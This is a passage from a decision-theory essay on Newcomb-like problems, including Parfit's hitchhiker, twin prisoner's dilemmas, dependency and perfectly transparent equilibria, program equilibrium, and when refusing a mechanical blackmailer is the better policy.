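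The hitchhiker decides whether to pay after the driver has decided whether to stop, and she has no means of binding herself. But if he reads her policy before he acts, he is replying to it, as a follower replies to a leader. She gets the leader's advantage without a prior move. Kovařík and colleagues prove a version of this. If someone subsidises the prediction, so that the predictor always makes it, the game becomes one in which the predicted player leads. (If both players can predict each other, it is much less clear who is leading whom.)

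A government that sets monetary policy is often in the hitchhiker's position. *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber, 2016) recounts an example from Broome in which the public forms an expectation about the money supply and the government then decides whether to expand it.

| | Public expects expansion | Public expects no expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Government expands | Inflation (third best) | More employment (best) |
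| Government does not expand | Recession (worst) | No change (second best) |

The government does better by expanding, whatever the public expects. A government that reasons like a two-boxer therefore expands, the public expects it to, and the result is inflation. If the public could tell that a government would not expand, that government would get its second-best outcome instead.

Being predictable helps the hitchhiker because she and the driver both gain from the trip. When one player's gain is the other's loss, being predictable can only help the predictor. Suppose one player picks a number and the other wins by guessing it. A leader could safely commit to picking at random, but the predictor in the 2023 model foresees even the outcome of a random pick, so the predictor wins every time.

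The power to predict can also hurt the player who has it. Kovařík and colleagues give this example, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without prediction, the column player always does better with Left, so the row player chooses Down and gets 2. If the row player can foresee the column player's choice before moving, the column player can choose Right, knowing that the best reply is Up, and the row player gets 1. The row player would therefore prefer to be unable to predict, even if predicting is free and voluntary. *Game theory and omniscience* similarly concludes that omniscience helps a player in some games and hurts in others.

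Sometimes one player's ability to predict the other leaves both worse off. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two people who could start a profitable business together. One could easily predict the password that the other will choose for a savings account, and steal the money. The other foresees the theft and turns down the partnership.

### A predictor that wants to be right

Weber goes back to Newcomb's original boxes and gives the predictor a single aim, to be right. The predictor puts either the million or nothing in the closed box, and then the agent chooses. She believes that, with some probability *p*, the predictor will be able to see her choice and change the contents before she is paid. The predictor loses if the contents don't match its announced rule, so it will make them match if it can.

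Taking both boxes adds $1,000 but carries a probability *p* of losing the million. An agent who cares only about average winnings should therefore take only B if *p* is at least 0.001, the ratio of the two prizes. The predictor knows *p* and can do the same calculation, so it fills B at the start if *p* is above that threshold and leaves it empty if *p* is below. Weber proves that this is the only equilibrium in which every later move is still the best one when the player makes it.

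In this equilibrium the predictor is never wrong, although it has no special insight into her mind and only has to work out how the game will go. Even if it knew nothing about the beliefs of the people it met, it would be right 99.9 percent of the time by filling every box, if their values of *p* were spread evenly between zero and one.

Weber keeps box B closed, but the agent's best choice would be the same if she could see inside, because it does not depend on what B contains at the start. When she sees the million, she should leave the thousand if she thinks there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that the predictor can still take the million back.

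That is sound advice for anyone who doubts that the contents are final, and a causal decision theorist would give it too, since the agent's choice may cause the predictor to empty the box. If the agent is certain that the contents are final, *p* is zero, she takes both boxes, and Weber's predictor will have left B empty. So the model resolves the paradox by dropping the stipulation that the contents are final, which the paradox depends on. Weber more or less accepts this, and calls the agent's belief the "secret ingredient". He also reads *p* as a measure of the predictor's inability to commit itself to what it first put in the box. The agent gains from this inability because it makes her own choice matter more.

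Weber finds one kind of agent who defeats the predictor, a risk-seeker who values an extra thousand dollars more once she has a million. For some values of *p*, she would take both boxes if she expected B to be full and only B if she expected it to be empty. She is therefore like the contrary agent, and neither way of filling the box at the start guarantees a correct prediction. The predictor could be sure of being right only by committing never to fill B, even when it could do so after seeing her choice. Weber calls this a noncredible threat, because if the agent did take only B, the predictor would want to fill it.

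### Two games in one story

*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) attributes the paradox to an ambiguity about who controls what. Benford, who published papers with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb would have taken only box B because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being.

Wolpert and Benford describe two players. Fearful thinks that the predictor has fixed how its forecast depends on her choice, so she can decide only how likely she is to take each option. Realist thinks that the predictor has fixed only the forecast, and that she can choose freely whatever the forecast was. Each is right about the game she has in mind, so Fearful should take only B and Realist should take both.

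The two games are incompatible. Suppose the forecast is right 99 percent of the time whichever option the player takes. If she chose by a coin toss unconnected to the forecast, it would be right only half the time. So if Realist can choose independently of the forecast, it can't be as accurate as Fearful assumes. Wolpert and Benford prove that this conflict arises at any accuracy above one half, unless the player is certain to choose one particular option. They conclude that Newcomb's question has no answer until someone says which game it describes.

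They also call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant. It doesn't affect the conflict between the games, but it does affect what a player should do in them. If the forecast were right only 50.01 percent of the time, even Fearful should take both boxes.

The distinction applies well to the hitchhiker, whose situation combines the two games. With probability *r* the driver responds to her policy, as Fearful supposes, and otherwise he doesn't, as Realist supposes. Since the story specifies *r*, everyone can agree on what each policy is worth. They still disagree about what she should do at the cash machine, where a causal decision theorist insists that she is in Realist's position, however accurately the driver judged her in the desert.

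Opening the boxes creates a further difficulty, because the agent can now see the forecast's result and respond to it, while the forecast depends on how she would respond. Neither of Wolpert and Benford's games includes this. Realist can set her own responses, but they don't affect the forecast, and Fearful's choice affects the forecast but can't be a response to it. Their analysis of the closed box therefore doesn't settle what to do when the box is open.

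### Predictions in everyday life

In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, Soares argues that Newcomb-like problems are everywhere because people have little control over what their faces, posture and habits reveal. When he worked at Google and needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, he pitched it slightly differently to each, depending on how he expected them to decide. He adds that a problem is Newcomb-like only if someone who was going to act differently would have leaked different information.

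His main example is a job interview. A candidate who comes across as confident gets the job, worth $100,000, however she behaves. If she comes across as shy and behaves timidly, she gets nothing. If she comes across as shy but behaves boldly, the interviewer laughs at her, which is as bad as losing $10. During the interview, timidity seems safer, because boldness can only hurt her. But people who are going to be timid come across as shy from the start, and people who are going to be bold come across as confident.

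*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* replies that such cases usually fail the test of screening off, using an old argument called the tickle defence. If an inclination produces both an act and something else, an agent who notices the inclination already has whatever information the act would give her. A candidate who notices that she is behaving shyly knows what impression she has made, and acting boldly in the tenth minute can't change the impression she made in the first minute. Bold candidates generally do well because most of them were confident to begin with, whereas she would be acting boldly only to benefit from the correlation.

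The same essay treats Soares's other examples similarly. If contemplating a betrayal produces a guilty look, the look appears whether or not the betrayal follows. Poker players who control their faces are sending signals by ordinary causal means. Resolving before the interview to be bold may well help by making the candidate more confident, and a causal decision theorist can recommend it for that reason. *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* likewise argues that the decision rules rarely disagree, and that one can often handle the cases where they do by changing other parts of the description.

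A commenter on the essay about confusions was not persuaded by its discussion of poker, arguing that trying to look like a player who won't fold isn't quite the same as being one. The author answered that being a certain kind of person is a habit built up over time, and that the habit causally affects how others react. The commenter replied that trying to acquire a habit is still different from already being that kind of person.

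The objection requires people to know their own motives only well enough to remove any link strong enough to act on, and how strong that is depends on the stakes. The candidate risks $10 for the sake of $100,000, so boldness would be worthwhile if it went with an increase of just over one in ten thousand in the chance that she had looked confident. Few people know themselves well enough to rule that out. But they also can't rule out an equally small link in the opposite direction, since a candidate who plans to force herself to be bold may look more nervous than one who doesn't. If a link is so small that nobody can tell its direction, it gives her no reason to be bold or to hold back.

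The hitchhiker has a better claim to influence than the candidate does, because the driver asks about the decision she will face. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, he might ask whether she has thought through what she will do, and whether she expects to think differently once she reaches the city. To answer honestly, she has to go through the reasoning she will use at the cash machine, and he watches her face as she does. If that reasoning ended in refusing to pay, he would probably see it. But if a new argument for keeping the money first occurs to her in the city, her face could not have shown it during the conversation. Unless he understood her better than she understood herself, acting on that argument would not have lost her the ride.

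## When each player predicts the other

The hitchhiker at the cash machine already knows what the driver did. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players choose before they know what the other has done, so each has a reason to predict the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version in which the players are psychological twins. The twins sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that they reason the same way. Each cooperates or defects.

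| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | Each gets $1,000,000 | Agent gets nothing; twin gets $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent gets $1,001,000; twin gets nothing | Each gets $1,000 |

A causal decision theorist defects because defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons identically, so each leaves with $1,000. An evidential decision theorist cooperates because her cooperating is evidence that her twin will too. A functional decision theorist asks what the reasoning she shares with her twin should conclude. She cooperates because they both get $1 million if that reasoning favours cooperating.

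The agent's own winnings in this table are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner may take or leave $1,000, and a prisoner who leaves it thereby gives the other a million. In both problems, the agent can take a thousand dollars, and nothing she does now affects whether she gets a million. The problems seem to differ only in whether the million depends on a prediction that she will leave the thousand, as in Newcomb's problem, or on the other prisoner leaving his, as in the dilemma.

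Lewis removes this difference step by step. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody has to believe the prediction, provided the money depends on a process that could have been used to predict the choice. One such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and watch what it does. The replica can be a poor one, and the easiest one to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

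People who accept the argument must give the same answer to both problems, but they can still disagree about which answer is right. Lewis would take the thousand in both, however alike the prisoners were. Leslie (1991) thought Lewis had not followed his own points to their conclusion. In Leslie's example, if the universe had two exactly matching halves, someone who wanted a bird killed in the other half would only have to throw a stone at one in her own. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and considered it as good as causing for getting things done. A two-boxer will answer that the person in the other half was going to throw the stone anyway.

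### How alike the players have to be

Let *q* be the probability that the twin makes the same choice as the agent, given whichever choice the agent makes. An evidential decision theorist then values her options at:

- cooperate: *q* × $1,000,000
- defect: *q* × $1,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,001,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − *q* × $1,000,000

Cooperation has the higher value when *q* is above 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 50.05 percent. This is also her threshold for taking only box B when it is closed. If the chance of a match differs between cooperators and defectors, the average of the two chances must exceed the threshold. Lewis gives the general formula for the threshold as (1 + *r*) / 2, where *r* is the ratio of the thousand to the million.

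Less generous payoffs raise the threshold. In *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, Badici (2023) gives each prisoner one year if both stay silent and nine if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. When their choices match with probability *q*, the average sentence is 10 − 9*q* years for silence and 9*q* for confession, so silence is better only if they match more than 55.6 percent of the time.

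The words "given whichever choice the agent makes" matter because a high overall chance of matching isn't enough to justify cooperating. J. Howard Sobel objected to Lewis that two prisoners can be almost sure to choose alike for unrelated reasons. Suppose each cooperates 99 percent of the time, independently of the other. Their choices match in about 98 percent of games, yet an agent who defects still meets a cooperator 99 times out of 100. Her chance of a match is 99 percent if she cooperates and 1 percent if she defects, which average 50 percent, so she should defect. Badici points out that this doesn't refute Lewis, who had in mind players who reason alike, not players who merely tend to do the same thing.

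José Luis Bermúdez raised a different objection. If the prisoners know that they are near-perfect replicas, they can rule out the outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects, so they no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. But Lewis's argument doesn't depend on near-perfect replicas. At *q* = 51 percent, the mismatched outcomes occur almost half the time, and causal and evidential decision theorists still disagree.

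A functional decision theorist can't rely on a 51 percent match so easily, because a shared upbringing could produce it even if the other player's choice didn't depend on her decision procedure. Even a shared decision theory may not be enough. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes that two followers of the same theory may model a problem differently, focus on different evidence, or take different shortcuts when the ideal calculation would take too long.

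### Seeing that the other player has cooperated

Now suppose the twin chooses first and the agent sees that the twin has cooperated. The agent is certain to get her million, and she can add a thousand by defecting, which would leave her twin with nothing. She is in the same position as someone who sees that box B is full. Causal and evidential decision theorists both defect, since the twin's choice is no longer in doubt.

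The game also recreates the predictor only if the first player cooperated because she expected the agent to cooperate in return. Similarity between the players no longer guarantees this, because they now face different questions and the same procedure can give a different answer to each. If the first player cooperates with everyone, the agent has no influence over her and gains a thousand dollars by defecting.

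The first player's own interests may not lead her to follow the predictor's rule, either. Suppose the agent would answer defection with defection. The first player can then get $1,000 by defecting, so she should cooperate if she sees more than one chance in a thousand that the agent will reciprocate. If half of all people reciprocate and she predicts their choices with 99 percent accuracy, someone she predicts will defect still has a 1 percent chance of reciprocating, so cooperating with that person has an expected value of $10,000. She therefore cooperates with everyone, so an updateless agent who takes those figures as given has no reason to reciprocate.

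Prediction matters more when the stakes are less lopsided. In this standard version of the dilemma, the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the first player should cooperate only if she thinks the agent is more than 50 percent likely to reciprocate, so her prediction can change what she does. If she predicts correctly with probability *p* and acts on her prediction, a policy of reciprocating gives the agent an expected payoff of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), and a policy of exploiting cooperators gives 3(1 − *p*) + *p*. Reciprocating is better when *p* is above two thirds, which is also the threshold for transparent boxes when box A holds half as much as box B.

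If neither player could see the other's choice, cooperation at these payoffs would require a 75 percent chance that their choices match. The required chance is lower when the agent can see the first move, because the agent can defect in return if the first player wrongly distrusts it.

### Dependency equilibrium

The only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect. Nash equilibrium assumes that if one player chose differently, the other's choice would stay the same. Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) drops that assumption.

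Let *p*(*b* | *a*) be the probability that the other player does *b* given that the agent does *a*, and let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the agent's payoff. A probability distribution over the outcomes of a game is a *dependency equilibrium* if, for every act *a* that she performs with positive probability and every alternative *a*′,

Σ *p*(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ *p*(*b* | *a*′) *u*(*a*′, *b*)

with the sums taken over *b*, and if the same holds for the other player. Each player thus does as well as she can, given what her own act would tell her about the other's. Robert Aumann's older *correlated equilibrium* also allows linked choices, but it has *p*(*b* | *a*) on both sides. A player who departs from *a* in that model still expects the behaviour that goes with *a*, so she defects.

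This table gives one dependency equilibrium for the payoffs above:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Agent defects | 12.5% | 37.5% |

If she cooperates, the other player also cooperates three times out of four, so her average payoff is 1.5. If she defects, she gets 3 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, which also averages 1.5, so she has no reason to prefer either act. This is one of a family of equilibria in which each player cooperates with probability *x* and has an expected payoff of 1 + *x*, ranging from both always defecting (*x* = 0) to both always cooperating (*x* = 1).

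When both players are certain to cooperate, the probability that one defects given that the other does is undefined. Spohn defines it as a limit, using distributions in which every outcome involving defection has a small positive probability. Joint cooperation passes the test as long as a defector would meet another defector at least half the time.

Spohn raises the main objection himself, that the concept looks like "causal nonsense" because each choice seems to depend on the other in a loop. He answers that a common cause can link two choices without either affecting the other. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus point out that the two criminals in the original story have had a long career together, which gave them plenty of time to form linked expectations before the police separated them.

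The answer explains how the choices could be correlated, but a causal decision theorist will still ask why a player should act on the correlation. The lesion in the smoking problem is also a common cause, but it gives nobody a reason to stop smoking. Spohn believes that causal reasoning can support cooperation once a model includes the state of mind that produces the act, but he only sketches the argument in his article.

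The concept also permits many outcomes. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low" and nothing otherwise. In one dependency equilibrium, they always choose differently, so both get nothing, and each expects that if one switched, the other would too. Spohn and colleagues prove that if an outcome is at least as good for every player as some dependency equilibrium, it is also a dependency equilibrium. This allows cooperation to be an equilibrium, but it leaves players with even more equilibria to choose among than Nash's definition does.

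Transparent boxes remove this reason for cooperating. Once the agent sees that the other player has cooperated, the probability that he cooperated no longer depends on her choice, so she defects. Spohn and colleagues define their equilibrium for games in which no player sees another's move, and leave games with successive moves for later.

Two other papers develop related concepts. *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* bases cooperation between twins on each one's belief that the other is similar, without mutual prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines an "embedded equilibrium" for learning agents and shows that it can reproduce all of Spohn's equilibria if the agents also receive correlated signals.

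### Perfectly transparent equilibrium

In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) assumes that the players foresee each other's choices perfectly, and that if one had chosen differently, the other would have foreseen that instead. He also assumes that they would have been rational whatever they had chosen, that they don't randomise, and that no player is indifferent between two outcomes.

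The solution comes from repeated elimination:

1. Work out the highest payoff that each player can guarantee herself.
2. Delete every outcome that gives some player less than her guarantee.
3. Work out the guarantees again, counting only the outcomes that remain, and repeat.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 3, defecting guarantees each player at least 1. A player who foresaw that she would get 0 would have defected, which rules out the two outcomes where only one player defects. Cooperating now guarantees 2, because joint cooperation is the only remaining outcome in which either player cooperates. Joint defection gives each player only 1, so it is ruled out too. The remaining outcome, joint cooperation, is the *perfectly transparent equilibrium*.

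Douglas Hofstadter had reached the same answer in the 1980s under the name of superrationality, but Hofstadter's argument needs a symmetric game. Fourny's doesn't, as another game in his paper illustrates:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | **6, 8** | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

If the players don't randomise, the only Nash equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which pays the row player 5 and the column player 6. The row player can guarantee 5 with Bottom, and the column player can guarantee 3 with Right. Ruling out outcomes that pay either player less than their guaranteed amount leaves (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). Among these, Top guarantees the row player 6 and Left guarantees the column player 8, so only (6, 8) remains, which is better for both players than the Nash equilibrium. The row player could get 7 by switching to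 Bottom if the column player stayed with Left, but a column player who foresaw the switch would not have chosen Left.

Fourny proves that a game has at most one such equilibrium and that no other outcome is better for everyone. He acknowledges that some games have none. In a hawk-dove game, for example, two doves might get 6 each, two hawks nothing, and a hawk who meets a dove 7 while the dove gets 2. Playing dove guarantees at least 2, so the outcome where both play hawk is eliminated first. A player who chooses hawk then gets 7 in every remaining outcome, which raises each player's guarantee to 7. No outcome gives both players 7, so all of them are eliminated. Two perfect predictors can therefore cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma but have no equilibrium in a game where each wants the other to give way.

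The argument has the same gap as functional decision theory. A player cooperates because defecting would have led to joint defection, but the elimination has already ruled out that outcome for players like her. Fourny has to reason about what he calls "impossible possible worlds", much as an agent who follows functional decision theory has to reason about an output that her procedure can't give.

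Earlier, Fourny (2014) applied the same assumptions to games in which players move in turn and proved that such games always have an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma where the second player sees the first player's move, this reasoning supports answering cooperation with cooperation, since a first player who foresaw betrayal would have defected. Under this solution, the player therefore leaves the thousand dollars, whereas under Spohn's the player takes it. But the solution has the same problem as others that assume infallible predictors, because a second player who has seen cooperation and considers defecting is considering something that the story rules out.

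### An agent who works out the prediction

An agent may be able to learn what is in box B without seeing inside it. Suppose the predictor took an hour to calculate its forecast, and the agent knows the method and has a much faster computer. She can repeat the calculation and learn the forecast before she chooses. Decision theorists call this case "agent simulates predictor", a name that appears in the title of *Example decision theory problem* on the AI Alignment Forum.

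If the agent repeats the predictor's calculation and gets "she will take only B", she knows the million is there as surely as if she could see it. An evidential decision theorist who would have taken only B without this knowledge now takes both boxes. The predictor can't follow all her thinking in an hour, but it may not need to. It will leave B empty if a short argument shows that she will repeat its calculation and take both boxes whatever the result. Her faster computer has then cost her a million dollars, and she would have paid not to have it, just as she would have paid for a blindfold in front of the open boxes.

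This case is harder for an updateless agent than the transparent boxes, where she can choose her policy before she looks inside. Here she deduces the forecast from facts she knew all along, so someone has to specify how much she had worked out when she chose her policy. If she had already deduced the forecast, she may treat it as settled, but she may also adopt a foolish policy if she chooses before she understands the game. The best time to choose is after she sees that the predictor rewards restraint and before she works out its forecast, but it is hard to turn that into a rule for other problems.

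An agent who follows functional decision theory can reason that the calculation she is repeating includes a conclusion about her own decision procedure. She then responds to learning the forecast as she would to seeing a full box, and leaves the $1,000. This is right only if the predictor's hour-long calculation depended on her procedure. If the predictor just assumed that everyone with a fast computer takes both boxes, or that nobody does, she has no influence over the forecast and should take both.

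Although the predictor acts first, either player can adapt to the other. The agent adapts if she computes the forecast and then picks her best reply, and the predictor adapts if it works out how she would reply to each forecast and fills the box accordingly. The player who leads, meaning the one the other adapts to, may therefore be the one who knows less. The agent gets the million by making her choice independent of what she has computed. A predictor that aims only to be right has no reason not to adapt to her. A player with its own goals may also want to lead, and if both insist on leading, their demands may be incompatible.

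### Programs that read each other's code

If two players try to predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other simulating her, and neither ever finishes. Computer scientists have found several ways around this for players who act through programs. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code as input and then cooperates or defects. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one while the other program stayed the same.

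The simplest cooperative program, which *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* credits to McAfee, cooperates if the text of the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In the twins' version of the dilemma, a player facing this program gets $1,000,000 by submitting the same code and at most $1,000 by submitting anything else. The program doesn't need to predict the other player, so no regress starts. But two players whose versions differ by a single variable name will both defect.

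A sturdier program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other rather than waiting forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem: if a system can prove that *a statement would be true if it were provable*, then it can prove the statement. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making the statement true. The programs can prove this conditional from the code of both programs. By Löb's theorem, they can then prove the statement itself, so they both cooperate, even if they have no code in common.

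Caspar Oesterheld's program uses simulation instead. With a small probability, say 1 percent, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of nested simulations averages about 100 levels before one cooperates unconditionally. Each level above copies that result, so both programs always cooperate. If a player submits a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates with it only 1 percent of the time. The player's expected payoff is then 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, the same as a two-boxer's with a predictor that is 99 percent accurate.

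Even when these programs are available, both players may still defect. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing only her own. But a player loses nothing by submitting McAfee's program or the proof-searching one against a program that always defects, because either one will defect too.

The essay on confusions argues that a player's choice of code causes the other program's behaviour in the ordinary way, although this looks like acausal influence because each program's act depends on what the other would do. A player writes her code before the other program reads it, and if she had written something else, the other program would have read something else. A causal decision theorist therefore has the same reason to submit a conditional program as she has to buy, before the predictor examines her, a device that stops her from taking the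 thousand. She will still defect in a dilemma where she can only cooperate or defect outright.

The proof-searching program ends up in the same position as the agent with the transparent boxes. It has proved that the other player will cooperate, so defecting would earn its owner another thousand dollars. It cooperates anyway because its code requires it to. Its success is therefore another case in which binding oneself in advance is beneficial, which two-boxers already accept can happen.

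Functional decision theorists may reply that their agents don't need to submit code or plan ahead, because they can cooperate on the spot. The essay answers that a player must have adopted functional decision theory either before the game or during it. If he adopted it before, a causal decision theorist could have committed to the same policy at the same time. If he adopts it during the game, someone has to show that his decision and the other player's depend on each other, and the fact that they share a theory doesn't establish that.

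The usual objection to the first half of this answer is that precommitment takes foresight. The second half requires the players to reason alike, which is harder to avoid. Psychological twins do so by stipulation. Two strangers who have both read Yudkowsky and Soares would each have to judge how closely the other's reasoning matches their own, and they can't read each other's code to find out.

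## Threats that rest on a prediction

The hitchhiker's driver and a blackmailer both approach people they think will pay. Being thought likely to pay helps the hitchhiker but harms the blackmailer's victim. So if an agent should pay the driver because he stopped on the prediction that she would, it seems that she should refuse to pay a blackmailer who chose her on the same prediction, even after his letter has arrived.

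### What makes something a threat

Schelling (1980), an economist who studied conflict and deterrence, defined a threat partly as a declaration that one will respond to another person's choice in a way one would plainly prefer to avoid when the time came. If a man tells a woman he will blow them both to bits unless she closes the window, she will believe him only if he has somehow left himself no alternative. A householder who tells a trespasser he will shoot is making a threat, but one who says he will call the police is only giving a *warning*, because he would want to call them anyway.

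Schelling argued that a threat works if the target believes the other side is committed to it, regardless of who would suffer more. He disagreed with other game theorists, who had held that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the person making it.

Carrying out a hard bargaining demand can also hurt the person who made it. Schelling imagines a buyer who makes a final offer and arranges to pay a heavy penalty if he ever amends it. If the seller holds out, the buyer goes without something he would have paid more for. But unlike the target of a threat that is carried out, the seller is no worse off than if the buyer had never appeared.

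| Proposal | Is someone who refuses worse off than if the two had never met? | Would the speaker rather not carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: "Pay, or I publish a secret that ruins us both" | Yes | Yes |
| Warning: "Leave, or I call the police" | Yes | No |
| Offer: "Pay the fare, or I drive on" | No | No |
| Hard bargaining demand: "That is my final price", from a buyer who would pay more | No | Yes |

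The middle column compares refusing with never having met the speaker. Philosophers call such a comparison point the *baseline* and disagree about which one to use. They need one because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, threats and offers have the same logical form: one person will bring something about if and only if the other does a certain thing. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company that sells a life-saving drug.

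Kiener, in *Coercion*, describes Nozick's 1969 distinction between two baselines, what would normally happen and what morality requires. They lead to different classifications in Nozick's example of an owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat one another. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

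By that test, the driver in the hitchhiker case may also be making a threat. If morality requires him to rescue a dying stranger for free, the hitchhiker would prefer that baseline, and his demand for $1,000 leaves her worse off than it. If he has no such duty, he is making her a generous offer.

Other baselines have their own difficulties. According to the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they had come to expect, but is only making them a poorer offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* discusses a man who proposes to give up watching television for a fee. If the recipient's preferences always set the baseline, he could count as coercing a neighbour who disapproves of the habit. A purely moral baseline has trouble with blackmail. As Kiener points out,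 someone may threaten to report a person's crimes unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, and nobody has a moral claim to have them kept quiet, so defenders of moral baselines have to add that the report has no proper connection with the demand.

An agent choosing a policy can avoid most of this. She needs to know what the other person would do to people who give in and to people who refuse, and how bad each outcome would be for her. If the slave owner would beat anyone who refused, and would have beaten the slave anyway, then refusing protects nobody, however wrong the beating is. Whether a proposal counts as a threat matters more to someone following a simple rule, such as "never give in to threats", because she has to pick a baseline, and the person she is dealing with may have picked a different one.

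### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares test their theory on a case they call *mechanical blackmail*. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the agent. He has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent sends him $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, he can't stop it. He doesn't want to incriminate himself, so he runs it if and only if he predicts that she would pay, and he predicts her perfectly. The program notifies her by letter. If the letter arrives, should she pay?

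Causal and evidential decision theorists pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can work this out, so he knows it is safe to blackmail them. Before the blackmail, either kind of theorist would gladly have bought a device that made paying impossible.

A functional decision theorist refuses to pay. If her procedure yields "pay" when she reads such a letter, the blackmailer foresees this, runs the program and gets his $1,000. If it yields "refuse", he foresees that, no letter comes, and she loses nothing. She also refuses in XOR blackmail, but there she does so because her answer has no influence on the termites, whereas here her policy influences whether the blackmailer starts the program at all.

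The same comparison tells her to pay the driver:

| | The hitchhiker's driver | The mechanical blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| Whom he approaches | People he expects to pay | People he expects to pay |
| What his approach is worth to someone who pays | A gain of $999,000 | A loss of $1,000 |
| What paying achieves once he has acted | Nothing | It prevents a loss of $1,000,000 |
| Causal and evidential decision theorists | Keep the fare | Pay |
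| Functional decision theorists | Pay | Refuse |

Causal and evidential decision theorists look at the third row, and functional decision theorists look at the first two. Judged from the desert, or from the day before the letter, the causal decision theorist has the wrong policy in both cases, because it leads the driver to leave her behind and the blackmailer to send the letter.

Someone who refuses to pay after the program has started gives up $1,000,000 to save $1,000. This never happens if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, but if he can make mistakes, she has to consider how often he will make them.

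### When refusing is the better policy

Let *M* be the damage and *K* the demand. Let *t* be the chance that an agent who would pay receives the threat, and *s* the chance that an agent who would refuse receives it. On average, the first policy costs her *tK* and the second costs her *sM*. So she should adopt a policy of refusing whenever

***sM* < *tK***

Equivalently, *s*/*t* must be smaller than *K*/*M*. If the demand is $1,000 and the damage is $1,000,000, a refuser's risk of receiving the threat must be less than 0.1 percent of a payer's.

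Yudkowsky and Soares assume that people who would pay always receive the threat. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 percent of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. Their agent therefore refuses, even after she has received the letter and knows that he has misjudged her. They also say that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011 percent. This must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average. At 0.11 percent, refusing would cost $1,100, so she would pay.

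This threshold is much stricter than the one for the boxes, where the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If a blackmailer predicts payers and refusers with the same accuracy *p*, then *s* is 1 − *p* and *t* is *p*, and refusing is better only when *p* is above *M* / (*M* + *K*), or about 99.9 percent. A functional decision theorist therefore leaves the thousand when the predictor in the box problem is right 99 percent of the time, but pays a blackmailer who is equally accurate.

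She would pay him much more than $1,000. At 99 percent accuracy, refusing costs her $10,000 on average, so paying is the better policy for any demand below about $10,100. At 99.9 percent, the limit falls to about $1,000. A less accurate blackmailer can therefore demand more from someone who reasons this way.

But he also risks more, because in the story he loses $1,000,000 himself if she refuses. A demand for $1,000 is therefore worth making only if he is more than 99.9 percent sure of getting it. If his readings are right 99 percent of the time, a reading that she will pay makes him that sure only if at least 91 percent of people pay. If fewer do, he threatens nobody, and she is safe whatever her own policy is. Other people's refusals then protect her, much as a hitchhiker who wouldn't pay can get a ride because most others do.

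The calculation also assumes that a single payment keeps the information secret for good. If the information still gets out one time in a hundred after she pays, each threat costs a payer $11,000 on average instead of $1,000, and the threshold rises from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. If instead the blackmailer comes back nine more times for the same amount, the threshold rises to 1 percent. Real blackmail victims have good reason to worry about both risks, so they may have a stronger case for refusing than the agent in the story.

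### Three threateners

Whether refusing deters a threat depends on how the other person decides whom to threaten. The table compares three people who make the same demand. The reader examines the agent's policy before acting and wrongly expects payment from one refuser in 10,000. The mass mailer sends a letter to everybody. The committed threatener has bound himself to threaten this agent, and to carry out the threat, whatever he expects her to do.

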